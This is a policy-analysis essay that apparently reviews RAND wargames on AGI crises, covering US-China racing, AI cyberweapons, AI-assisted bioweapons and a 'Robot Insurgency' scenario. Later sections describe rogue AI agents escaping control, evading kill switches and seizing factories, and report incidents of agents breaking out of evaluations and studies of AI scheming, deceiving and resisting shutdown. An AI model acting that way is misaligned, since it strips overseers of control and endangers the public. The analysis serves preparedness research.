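| **US keeps to the baseline** | US 6, China 6 | US 2.6, China 7.4 |
| **US accelerates** | US 7.4, China 2.6 | US 5, China 5 |

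If China keeps to the baseline, the United States gets 7.4 by accelerating and 6 by also keeping to the baseline. If China accelerates, the United States gets 5 by accelerating and 2.6 by keeping to the baseline. Accelerating is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both kept to the baseline.

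Now raise the cost of the danger from 1 to 4. A country that accelerates alone gets only 4.4, so it would rather stay at the baseline and collect 6, as long as the other does the same. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. The dividing line is the value of the edge that a country gains by accelerating alone:

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

In the example this is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when the harm from the shared danger is less than 2.4. When the harm is greater, mutual restraint becomes stable, though mutual racing remains stable too. The formula fits the disagreement among the players in Two Moonshots well. Players who feared falling behind thought *A* − *B* was large, while those who feared AGI itself thought *c* was large.

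But in turn 1 the players hear that China has already decided to accelerate. In both versions of the model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because one reckless program is enough to cause the full harm and holding back would no longer prevent it. An understanding with China then makes sense only if Beijing can still be persuaded to slow down.

That conclusion depends on an assumption that Abraham and colleagues say future work might change. Two reckless programs could be more dangerous than one. If the danger in the example is set at 1 when one country races and 4 when both do, the United States gets 2 by joining the race and 2.6 by staying out, so it does better by holding back even though China is racing. Players who argue about whether to match China are partly arguing about how much danger a second program adds.

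### How time and checking change the game

A real race takes years, so each country can respond to what the other does. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. Both countries might agree to keep to the baseline, with the understanding that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on.

Whether this threat deters cheating depends on how likely AGI is to arrive in a given round. Under the first set of numbers, a country that cheats gets its edge of 2.4 only if AGI arrives in that round, before the other responds. After that, both are racing and the edge is gone, but the danger, which subtracts 1, remains. Assuming ordinary progress brings the same benefit at either speed, a 10 percent chance of AGI in a round makes the edge worth 0.24 on average, which is less than the danger subtracts, so cheating is a bad idea. At 50 percent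 the edge is worth 1.2, enough to make cheating the better choice.

So a belief that AGI is close makes cooperation harder, even if it doesn't affect the players' tempers, and China's 12-month schedule is therefore bad for an agreement. The time it takes to detect cheating matters for the same reason, because a round in effect lasts until the other side can respond. If Washington needed six months to notice that Beijing had sped up, AGI might well arrive first, but the temptation to cheat would be much smaller if it needed only two weeks.

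Large AI projects leave some traces. Brundage notes that they need enormous numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies make, and data centers that use a lot of electricity. However, a country can run a data center abroad, outsiders can't easily tell what the chips are doing, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. He thinks the United States and China could still find common ground on human oversight of AI, on protecting the most capable systems from theft, and on keeping AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. An understanding on only these subjects would require less trust than a promise to slow down.

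Other models lead to different conclusions because they give the two countries different choices. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other, so both do. Repeating the game worsens the rivalry, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' model it can support restraint. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible only after adding dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In Abraham and colleagues' single-round game, that holds only if the danger outweighs the advantage of racing and each side expects the other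 to hold back.

These models show which beliefs matter, but a President can't use them to determine which game the country is in. A facilitator could ask players how much better they think it is to be first than second, how much danger racing adds, and how soon the US would know if China cheated. If two players give the same answers but recommend different things, at least one has probably made a mistake, which is worth finding before they advise anyone.

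### Acting on the belief

Leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a false belief in a decisive lead could cause a war. Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Weisiger thinks AGI's military advantage would be modest, but agrees that pursuing AGI would be destabilizing if leaders believed the advantage would be large.

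Kreps thinks a faster race could be safer because the riskiest time is the long period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have and may misjudge them. She compares this period with the early nuclear era and its crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But she assumes enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress. In Two Moonshots, Washington learns of the Chinese program from its intelligence agencies, and the American company's claim still needs checking. Speeding up under those conditions would shorten the period of uncertainty but also leave less time to correct a mistake. Brundage adds that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind allow them to relax safeguards if others do.

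In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient as an alternative to an all-out race. Their aim is to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American progress. In a session of Two Moonshots, the strategy would appeal to players who doubt that the first country to reach AGI wins everything but don't trust China enough to make an agreement with it. It would appeal much less to those who expect self-improving AI to make the leader impossible to catch.

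In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), two of whom had reported on Two Moonshots, argue that the benefits of AI require two things that depend on each other: people need a way to live with AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and rival powers need enough stability between them to make this possible. On that view, a player's strategy is incomplete if it ignores the danger of AGI in order to beat China, or if it ignores China.

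CNAS likewise advises Washington to balance rivalry with China against coordination. Its recommendations include keeping American technology out of China's AI development, talking to China about AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. CNAS also wants an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. That exercise would need a team to play China, because whether intervening is wise depends on how Beijing would respond.

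## When people use advanced AI as a weapon

In Cyber Surprise, China suddenly fields an AI system for cyberattacks that outclasses American defenses. In Viral Uplift, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. People direct the AI in both scenarios, but players wanted to go after the AI in Cyber Surprise and doubted that anyone could contain the AI in Viral Uplift. RAND reported on six runs of Cyber Surprise in March 2026, bringing the total across its reports on US scenarios to 26.

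### Cyber Surprise

Governments have had cyber weapons for decades, so it may not be obvious why a better one would be a crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) writes that people have long called these weapons strategic, but attackers have almost always used them tactically. Cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects. Sulmeyer says this is because attackers can't confidently predict what an operation will do, have to work through complicated secrecy rules, and can't assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

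AI agents mainly remove the shortage of experts. A government can train only so many elite hackers a year, but it can run as many copies of an agent as its computers allow. Sulmeyer expects AI to affect the other two limits too, but not equally. If attackers get much better at breaking in and only slightly better at predicting effects, they will do more damage they didn't intend. An operation against a naval base might also cut power to hospitals in a nearby city.

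RAND's Jim Mitre had warned the Senate Armed Services Committee of a sudden leap like this, saying AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). His example was a first cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind. A President who believes China has such a weapon has a reason to act before China uses it, because there may be fewer ways to respond afterward.

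According to a short summary of RAND's report, the players favored an aggressive response. They wanted the United States to obtain or disrupt the Chinese model and to build an equally good one. They were less sure what to tell allies and how much to disclose.

Each measure has a sensible argument behind it. If American intelligence obtained a copy of the model, defenders could run it against their own networks, see which flaws it found and fix those first. They would also learn how capable it was, which they would otherwise have to guess from its attacks. Disrupting the model would give defenders more time. An American equivalent would let the President threaten to respond in kind and help defenders look for flaws without a stolen copy.

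The players' preference also fits what Predd and colleagues saw in Two Moonshots, where people who believed in a first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice. But players in Two Moonshots could argue about whether being first mattered. In Cyber Surprise, RAND wrote a Chinese advantage into the crisis, so even a cautious player had to assume that American defenses were inadequate. The six runs are therefore weaker evidence of what officials would recommend if the intelligence were ambiguous, as it probably would be in the first days of a real crisis.

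The measures would also be hard to carry out. To steal or damage the model, American hackers would have to enter networks that China could be using the same model to protect. A spy inside the program might do better, but an agency can't recruit one on the day of the crisis. Destroying one copy would only delay China if it keeps backups at several sites. For example, if sabotage gained three months and American power companies needed a year to repair their worst flaws, they would still be exposed for nine months to a country the United States had just attacked.

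Building an equal model has a similar problem, because the United States could match China's AI and still be vulnerable for a long time. AI can find flaws very quickly, but a hospital or a water company has to test each repair, schedule the downtime and perhaps replace equipment whose maker no longer updates it.

### What to tell allies and the public

The players had good reason to be unsure about disclosure, because disclosure conflicts with the aggressive part of their advice. A secret operation against the model works best if Beijing doesn't know that Washington is worried about the model. A useful public warning has to reach thousands of companies, so Beijing would hear it too and could then move the model, make more copies or use it immediately.

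Keeping companies and allies uninformed also carries risks. American companies run many of the networks that the model threatens, and they can't defend against an attack they haven't heard about. Allies share military networks and intelligence with the United States, so a weakness in an ally's systems may give China a way into American ones. Allies might also object to an operation that could bring Chinese retaliation on them, and they would be angrier if they learned of it afterward.

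Officials could tell companies and allies which systems to repair without saying how they learned of the flaws or what they think of China's AI. That would protect the source for a while, although a sudden rush of urgent repairs would be a clue. This approach also works only for flaws the government has already identified, and the scenario is alarming because China's AI may have found many others.

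A group that spends two hours on theft, sabotage and secrecy may overlook what the rest of the government can do. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) provides guiding questions for decisions about AI that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. The questions cover diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce and work with private companies, as well as military and intelligence operations. A facilitator could use them to check what the players had ignored. The paper also recommends strengthening critical infrastructure and using AI for cyberdefense, which would help whether or not an operation against the model succeeded.

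Since RAND writes the second turn in advance, players who recommend sabotage never face a Chinese response to it. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise with a different design, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. On July 21, 2026, members of both parties from two House committees played Washington in a cyber crisis set in summer 2027, and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

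An opponent that responds can expose a bad plan in ways that a prewritten second turn can't. But the agent's behavior may still be a poor guide to this crisis, because documented operations include only those that somebody discovered, and most states have little experience of a rival sabotaging their most valuable AI system. Chinese leaders in that position might act in ways that neither their doctrine nor their record suggests.

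### Viral Uplift

"Uplift" is the usual term for help from AI that lets people do something they could not have done alone, or not as quickly. The pandemic in Viral Uplift begins with an accident, so the players initially have no attack to respond to. But several states and nonstate groups are racing to acquire similar AI-enabled biological weapons. The players have to respond to the current outbreak while trying to prevent another, which could be deliberate.

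Shenk and colleagues found that the players' advice consistently depended on four key issues.

**Is AI a force multiplier or a game changer?** If AI is a force multiplier, it makes existing weapons programs faster and cheaper. The dangerous actors are then mostly those that intelligence agencies already watch, and the government needs more of the defenses it already has. If AI is a game changer, it lets people nobody is watching build weapons, or makes possible weapons that existing defenses can't handle.

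People who expect AI to be only a multiplier usually argue that biological work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments rely too much on this assumption. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who succeeded at complex chemical work to build an explosive. They argue that language models can put into words what such a project needs to succeed, so attackers' lack of hands-on training may protect the public less than evaluators assume.

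One amateur's success shows that it is possible to get past the barrier, but not how many people could do it, and the example is chemical, not biological. These limits would seriously weaken an argument about ordinary crime, but they matter less for a weapon that could start a pandemic, because a government that stops 99 groups out of 100 may still face a catastrophe.

The two positions are also closer than they sound. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, ran its own exercise on a fictional pandemic made possible by AI. NTI concludes in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* that AI is lowering the barriers to biological weapons and increasing the harm they could do. These two effects multiply. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI triples both the number of groups able to cause a pandemic and the deaths each pandemic would cause. If every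 group is equally likely to act, expected deaths rise ninefold, although neither change looks revolutionary by itself.

**Should the government restrict models or pursue the people who would misuse them?** A restriction on a model applies to everyone who uses it, including people no agency has heard of, but it fails when someone can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Pursuing particular groups doesn't restrict scientists, but the government has to know who those groups are, and it can't use arrests to stop a foreign state.

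The answer depends partly on the first dispute. If AI mainly helps known weapons programs, it makes sense to concentrate on them, but if it helps a great many unknown people, nobody can watch them all and restricting models looks better. Restrictions may also come too late for some actors. By the time of the scenario, several are already seeking the weapons, and some may have a copy of a suitable model, which a new rule for American companies would not take away. According to a summary of the exercises on the website ThinkTankWeekly, participants saw a need for both approaches.

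**Where do the thresholds for deterrence and escalation lie?** A government that wants to deter a biological attack has to decide whether it would respond when someone seeks the weapon, makes it or uses it. If the United States threatens to respond as soon as a state seeks such a weapon, it may have to punish a country whose laboratory turns out to be working on vaccines. If it waits until somebody uses one, it will respond only after people have begun to die. A vague threat avoids committing the President in advance, but a rival may not realize how close it is to provoking a response.

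The accident makes this harder, because a threat can influence a decision to attack but can't influence a decision that nobody makes. The threat might make a weapons program more careful, but it might also lead a government to hide a leak for fear of retaliation, when an early warning could save many lives. There is a case for treating a state that reports an accident much more leniently than one that conceals it, though that could seem to excuse having the program at all.

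**How much scientific and commercial progress should the country give up for security?** The same AI abilities can help someone make a weapon or a medicine. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic acknowledged the danger and said that protein design and other research biology capabilities were not generally available in its most capable model.

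In a pandemic, a broad restriction could also slow the search for a treatment. Guerra, one of the RAND researchers whose work Axios describes, wants only legitimate scientists to have access to the data most useful for misuse. That would leave most research unrestricted. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as legitimate, and a famous university would probably qualify more easily than a small company or a laboratory in a poor country.

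Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. These are worth having however events turn out, so they are easier to agree on than any of the four disputed issues.

### How containment changed the advice

The ThinkTankWeekly summary says the Viral Uplift exercises suggested that advanced AI capabilities probably could not be contained. Participants therefore favored resilience, including more medical countermeasures, partnerships with companies and better ways to detect threats.

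NTI's exercise led to the slightly more hopeful conclusion that existing security arrangements are not equipped for biological threats that use AI, but governments or companies could intervene at several points. The two findings are compatible because someone who has a capable model still has to take other steps before using it as a weapon, and a government can make some of those steps harder without getting the model back.

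The players' advice in Cyber Surprise makes the most sense if China's model still exists in only a few places. Disrupting it is worthwhile only if China can't quickly replace it and nobody else has one. Obtaining it creates another copy that the United States has to protect from theft, so a player who wants to keep the capability from spreading should be wary of doing that.

The advice probably differs more because of how many actors have the capability, or soon will, than because one scenario is about computers and the other about disease. If criminal gangs obtained an equally good cyber model in a second turn, sabotage in China would achieve little and the players would have to focus on repairing networks. If a single laboratory had the only AI able to design the virus, the players might want to seize or disable it. RAND could test this by running Cyber Surprise and telling some groups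 that only China has the model and others that five countries do.

### Where aggressive action could escalate

An American operation to steal the Chinese model could start the cyberwar it was meant to prevent. To copy the model, hackers need deep access to the computers that hold it, and they could often use that access to destroy it. If Chinese engineers discover the intrusion, they may not be able to tell espionage from the start of an attack, and Beijing would then have a reason to use the model as a weapon before losing it.

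Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep relations between rival states stable. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and the RAND post *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses it. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, either by quietly degrading the AI's training or by physically damaging data centers. States that expect this should be reluctant to make the bid. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

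A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, which is hard to mistake, whereas a saboteur acts on an estimate of a rival's progress and intentions that may be wrong. In Cyber Surprise, the threat of sabotage also comes late, because China has already deployed the model and could use any surviving copy to retaliate.

Building an equal model avoids an immediate attack, but it may give each country a reason to strike first in a crisis if each has a weapon that could prevent the other from striking back. The danger would be smaller if both could retaliate by other means, or if each used its AI to repair its networks faster than the other could break into them. So a recommendation to match China is safer when it includes a plan for defense.

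In Viral Uplift, the corresponding risk is a strike on a suspected weapons laboratory. The strike could release what the laboratory holds, kill the people who best understand it, and lead other states to hide or speed up their programs. If the laboratory was making vaccines, the strike would also damage the pandemic response.

Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to keep as many long-term options open as possible. In Cyber Surprise, that would favor protecting military communications and essential services first, and delaying sabotage until officials knew more about the model. But the repairs may take longer than China is willing to wait. A President who follows this advice accepts a period of vulnerability and hopes that American nuclear and conventional forces will deter Beijing from exploiting it.

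## When AI agents act under no one's control

In Robot Insurgency, the AI turns out to have no people behind it whom the United States could threaten, arrest or make a deal with, as it could in Cyber Surprise and Viral Uplift. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with groups that ranged from one of mostly junior analysts to one made up entirely of current and former officials.

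In turn 1, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the computer-controlled equipment in water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the country, and similar attacks have occurred around the world, according to a fictional intelligence assessment. Nobody knows who is responsible. In turn 2, set a week later, the players receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attacks. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

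*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger attack on the same area. Robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railways. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. A hostile state could direct such an attack, and so could an AI that had escaped human control. The hijacked machines might behave the same way in either case, so officials couldn't tell from the damage alone which was responsible.

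### Who did it?

Smith and colleagues report that players would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war. They wanted a response assertive enough to deter Beijing from making a further move elsewhere, particularly in the Taiwan Strait. Their concern is reasonable, because an attack on American roads, power and water would be a good way to distract Washington during an invasion of Taiwan. To prevent an invasion, the United States would have to mobilize quickly, and it would want Beijing to notice.

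Players thought the government might need a broad international coalition if terrorists were responsible, and they wanted China in it. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. Cleaning up American networks would achieve little if the agents could return from Chinese data centers.

The US government can't mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time. To stop the agents, each country would have to tell the other which of its systems the agents had entered and how. Beijing would be unlikely to share this information while American forces were preparing to fight near Taiwan, because an enemy could use it to plan an attack. But asking China for help would also be dangerous if China had launched the attack itself, because Beijing would get a report on the damage, a list of remaining weaknesses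 and several more days to prepare its next move.

The President would need to cooperate with China if either of the other two suspects, terrorists or a rogue AI, were responsible, so the most urgent question is whether China did it. If investigators could rule China out on the first day, the President could choose a diplomatic direction even if they had learned nothing else. They would still need to tell terrorists from a rogue AI, because arrests can stop people but not agents that nobody directs.

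A calculation with invented numbers shows how sure officials would need to be that China was responsible. The numbers measure the harm to the United States in each case, and for simplicity the only suspects are China and a rogue AI.

| | China did it | A rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mobilize against China** | 10 | 100 |
| **Cooperate with China** | 50 | 20 |

If there is a 60 percent chance that China launched the attack, the expected harm is 46 from mobilizing and 38 from cooperating. Officials should therefore cooperate with China even though they think it is probably guilty. Mobilizing is better only if the chance is above two-thirds. If the harm from confronting China during a rogue AI's attack were 200 instead of 100, the chance would have to be above 82 percent. Two players can agree on the intelligence and still give opposite advice because they disagree about how harmful each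 mistake would be.

The players could wait for better evidence, but waiting is risky too. In the scenario, getting an answer takes a week, and by then the agents are in the factories. A week could also be too long if China were about to move against Taiwan.

The exercise eventually gives players a clearer answer than they would probably get in reality. Investigators might show that an AI agent carried out the attack, but it is much harder to show that nobody was giving it orders. A state that wanted to avoid retaliation would have a strong reason to make its agents look uncontrolled. Even if investigators could show that no one controlled the agents, they would still need to find out who built them, and the tools that players wanted for tracing an agent's origin would help with this. If the agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory, China would be partly to blame and would also have the most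 useful information about them. The United States might then have to choose between punishing China and getting that information.

Players also worried that China or another state would exploit the crisis, and they wanted ways to deter this. So even a government that cooperated with China against the agents would need to keep some military pressure on it. A government can do both if the pressure is modest and Beijing knows its purpose. The players objected to combining deep cooperation with rapid mobilization.

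The Chinese government might be more receptive than an American official would expect. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. But a domestic plan doesn't commit China to sharing anything with the United States.

### What they could do without knowing

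The players identified three no-regret actions: strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, especially command and communications; isolating data centers that might be compromised; and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

A no-regret action can still do harm. Isolating a data center could cut off a hospital or a bank that depends on it, and if the data center turned out not to be compromised, the government would have caused that harm without any benefit. The case for isolation therefore depends on the evidence against that particular data center. Planning takes few resources, and stronger defenses are useful against any attacker, although much of the work of building them takes longer than a week.

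Measures that nobody would regret are harder to find before a crisis. Vermeer and colleagues considered restricting what robots can do and found few options, if any, that would work broadly without harming American competitiveness. A robot that can move freely and handle objects is more useful to its owner and also to anyone who hijacks it.

In all four runs, players also asked whether more attacks were coming. They said that not knowing would push them toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Their uncertainty about who the attacker was, however, gave them a reason for caution. A group that had just agreed not to blame China too early could therefore still decide on drastic action for fear of another attack.

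Investigators can estimate the danger of another attack without knowing who carried out the first, as long as they know which flaw it used and how many other machines have that flaw. A flaw in one company's delivery vehicles puts those vehicles at risk, while a flaw in software that many manufacturers use could expose cars, drones and pumps at once. This analysis may be faster than identifying the attacker, and officials can also use it to determine which machines to switch off.

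### What to switch off

All four groups doubted that a nationwide shutdown was feasible and asked about a targeted one. A targeted shutdown is also difficult, because a machine can't always stop safely where it is. Vermeer and colleagues note that a malfunctioning robot in a crowd may be able to stand still, but a drone has to come down somewhere. They propose that machines first try to avoid people, then try to avoid critical infrastructure, and then try to reach a safe place and wait for repair. Manufacturers would have to fit machines with receivers that can accept such a command.

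An attacker who learned to imitate the shutdown signal could stop every ambulance with a receiver, and one who already controlled a machine might make it ignore the signal. Some players therefore suggested building physical switches into the machines. These would be harder to defeat remotely, but a national shutdown would be very slow if someone had to go to each machine to use them.

Switching off the AI agents is a separate problem, since they can keep running after every compromised robot has stopped. AI companies are building ways to stop their systems in an emergency, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

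Players also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect before the attackers reached it. They didn't know what most needed protection, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors, which cover most of what a modern country depends on, including energy, water, food and finance. But officials also need to know which important facilities are exposed, because an essential plant may already have no connection to outside networks. Some exposed plants may be unable to run without their connection, so disconnecting them would shut them down, just as an attack could.

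The players realized that their emergency measures would have serious economic and social effects, and asked for estimates. For example, if the government stopped every autonomous vehicle at the Los Angeles ports to prevent an attack, much of the cargo would stop too. Vermeer and colleagues add that trained people may be scarce if robots have taken over much of the work, so officials couldn't assume that human drivers and repair crews would be available. A long power cut could easily kill more than 26 people. Players who recommend a shutdown should therefore compare its harm with that of the further attacks it might prevent, although two hours is not enough time to estimate either.

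Smith and colleagues don't say how many groups raised the list of infrastructure or the economic effects.

### What to ask of civilians

Two of the four groups discussed how the public would react. In turn 1, they wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their preferred response. In turn 2, they considered what people might do on their own to protect themselves from the machines.

*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticizes the assumption behind the first concern. Lawson argues that the cybersecurity debate has repeated the same claims for thirty years, namely that catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterward. Lawson was writing about AI companies' exercises, but officials in a RAND session may also wrongly expect panic and withhold information that people need to protect themselves. A facilitator could ask players what they expect people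 to do, since "panic" might mean anything from looting to keeping children home from school.

Players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the threat was so large that it might require something like civil defense. Others thought such vigilantism would destroy equipment the country needed to end the crisis and could make the damage worse.

The case for destroying a machine is strongest when it is plainly attacking people and nobody else can stop it. The case is much weaker for the millions of machines that might be compromised, because a civilian can't tell which ones are. A frightened crowd could wreck a drone carrying medicine or a vehicle bringing engineers to a power station. Breaking a robot also doesn't stop the AI agents, which can keep running in a data center and directing other machines.

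The government could instead ask people to switch off their own devices, remove the batteries where possible, keep away from other machines and report any that behaved strangely. Most of this can be undone if the government is wrong. These steps would not be enough if armed robots were moving through a city, and the players who favored civil defense would then have a better argument. The right instruction therefore depends partly on what the machines are doing, which the scenario only outlines.

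### How to fight agents that don't answer

In turn 2, the players had to guess at the agents' goals and said they needed to understand a rogue AI's motives and psychology. If officials knew that the agents were taking factories to build more computers, they could predict which factories the agents would go after next. If the agents were following an old, badly worded instruction, the person who gave it might know how to make them stop. Officials would also need to know something about the agents' goals to deter them, because a threat works only if the agents understand it and value something they could lose.

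The word "psychology" may suggest the wrong kind of expert. Questioning can reveal something about a person, but officials facing a rogue AI might learn more from its training, its instructions and the computers it has already entered. Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) rejects the idea that AI agents go rogue, even though it describes a "hacking spree" by well-known agents in 2026. If agents don't go rogue, understanding what they want requires identifying the people who built and instructed them, which is a problem of attribution.

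Players in all four runs wanted to attack the agents even though they didn't know the agents' goals. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Gruetzemacher (2026), in a framework for managing such incidents, distinguishes between containing an AI and neutralizing the threat. Isolating a data center contains the AI and may give responders more time, while using pulse weapons is an attempt to neutralize the threat.

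*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined the most extreme form of that attempt, in which the United States detonates nuclear warheads in space. At its strongest, the resulting electromagnetic pulse reaches 50,000 volts per meter, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna and possibly destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, leaving about 50 volts in the same antenna. Large data centers may have this kind of protection.

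Each detonation would also cover a limited area. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse reaches about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150. The detonations would have to be staggered because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. If the agents had shielded machines or backups, they might recover, while the United States might have crippled the electricity and communications that people needed to fight them.

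Vermeer also considered a global internet shutdown. It could slow the agents' spread and coordination, but the internet's many alternative routes would make it difficult, and it would disrupt essential services. The third option was to release specialized AI to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing resources. That would do less collateral damage if it worked, but nobody knows whether it would, and the specialized AI might also escape control.

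Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, which supports the view of many players that an effective response might be nearly impossible. But the analysis leaves out local measures such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centers, so it gives no reason to abandon the milder measures on the players' list, which could still work if officials found the agents early. It does strengthen the case for prevention. A separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), urges governments and developers to build a strong safety culture and design security into AI systems from the start.

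### Does the scenario assume too much?

Someone who doubts that AI agents could spread around the world and seize factories may object that RAND assumes this in its scenario. The players never have to decide whether it is possible, because they learn in the briefing that it has happened.

RAND says it emphasizes loss of control because of the size of the potential danger. That is a good reason to spend two hours on a response. It isn't evidence that the event is likely, but Girven says the exercises aren't meant as predictions. The players wanted to know who had attacked before deciding what to do about China, which would have been just as sensible if the agents had never reached a factory.

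The objection does weaken some of the other findings. Players thought the agents might be nearly impossible to stop because they had already spread so far, but RAND had decided how far they would spread. The scenario also jumps from an unexplained attack to worldwide infection. Players never have to decide what to do when the agents have been found on only a few hundred computers, which may be when good decisions would matter most.

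Before the events of turn 2 could happen, the agents would have to escape from a laboratory, copy themselves, find enough computing power to keep running, avoid detection and learn to operate unfamiliar machinery. A very capable model may need specialized chips that few buildings contain, so defenders would have few places to search. Vermeer's most dangerous AI can also function without human maintainers, which is a demanding assumption while data centers and power stations still need people to repair them.

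The first of these steps became more plausible in 2026. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) describes how agents broke out of evaluations that summer and reached real systems. AI companies quickly tightened their restrictions, but Verma argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with the agents' capabilities. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) treats a cyber incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a containment failure that revealed deep flaws in the leading companies' security. Gruetzemacher also points to research in which AI systems schemed, deceived people and resisted shutdown.

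These incidents show that agents can escape their developers' containment, but not that they can survive a determined effort to remove them, let alone run a factory. Even the damage in turn 1 would be unusual among the cyberattacks that Sulmeyer reviewed.

*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half of the respondents worked or had worked for the Defense Department. Their estimates help explain why senior people would agree to play, but they are opinions about the risk. Lawson warns against a circular argument in which serious people rehearse a disaster and others treat the rehearsal as evidence that the disaster is coming.

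RAND could answer much of the objection by varying the second turn. One group might learn that the agents occupy three known data centers, another that they have spread widely but can't run without specialized chips, and a third that they are everywhere. If all three groups wanted the same things, their advice wouldn't depend on how far the agents had spread, which is the most doubtful part of the scenario. If only the third group asked for pulse weapons, RAND would know that the request came from assuming the agents were everywhere.

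## How business leaders and European officials responded

In the American scenarios, players struggled to establish what was happening and needed help from companies they didn't control. These problems may not all be peculiar to Washington, which has a rivalry with China to manage. RAND has also run exercises with European officials, and with players in the roles of business and civil society leaders, and these participants ran into several of the same problems in quite different crises.

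### FlowGPT

RAND Europe ran three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Fifteen to twenty officials attended each session. They played members of a cabinet, which usually has to make decisions itself, whereas the American Principals Committee only recommends them.

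In turn 1, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In turn 2, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safety constraints and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it.

### When do attacks become a crisis?

Shamir and colleagues report that officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Criminals routinely attack companies and hospitals, and national agencies deal with it. With FlowGPT, criminals were attacking faster and more often, and the officials had to decide when a routine problem had become a national crisis. Nobody had that problem in Robot Insurgency, where hijacked machines had killed 26 people.

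The delay can be harmful. If there are 100 serious attacks a week and the number doubles every week, a cabinet that argues for three weeks will then face 800 a week. But if the number levels off at 150, emergency measures taken in the first week would disrupt a lot of lawful business to stop a modest increase in crime. In the first week, the officials can't tell whether attacks will keep doubling or level off.

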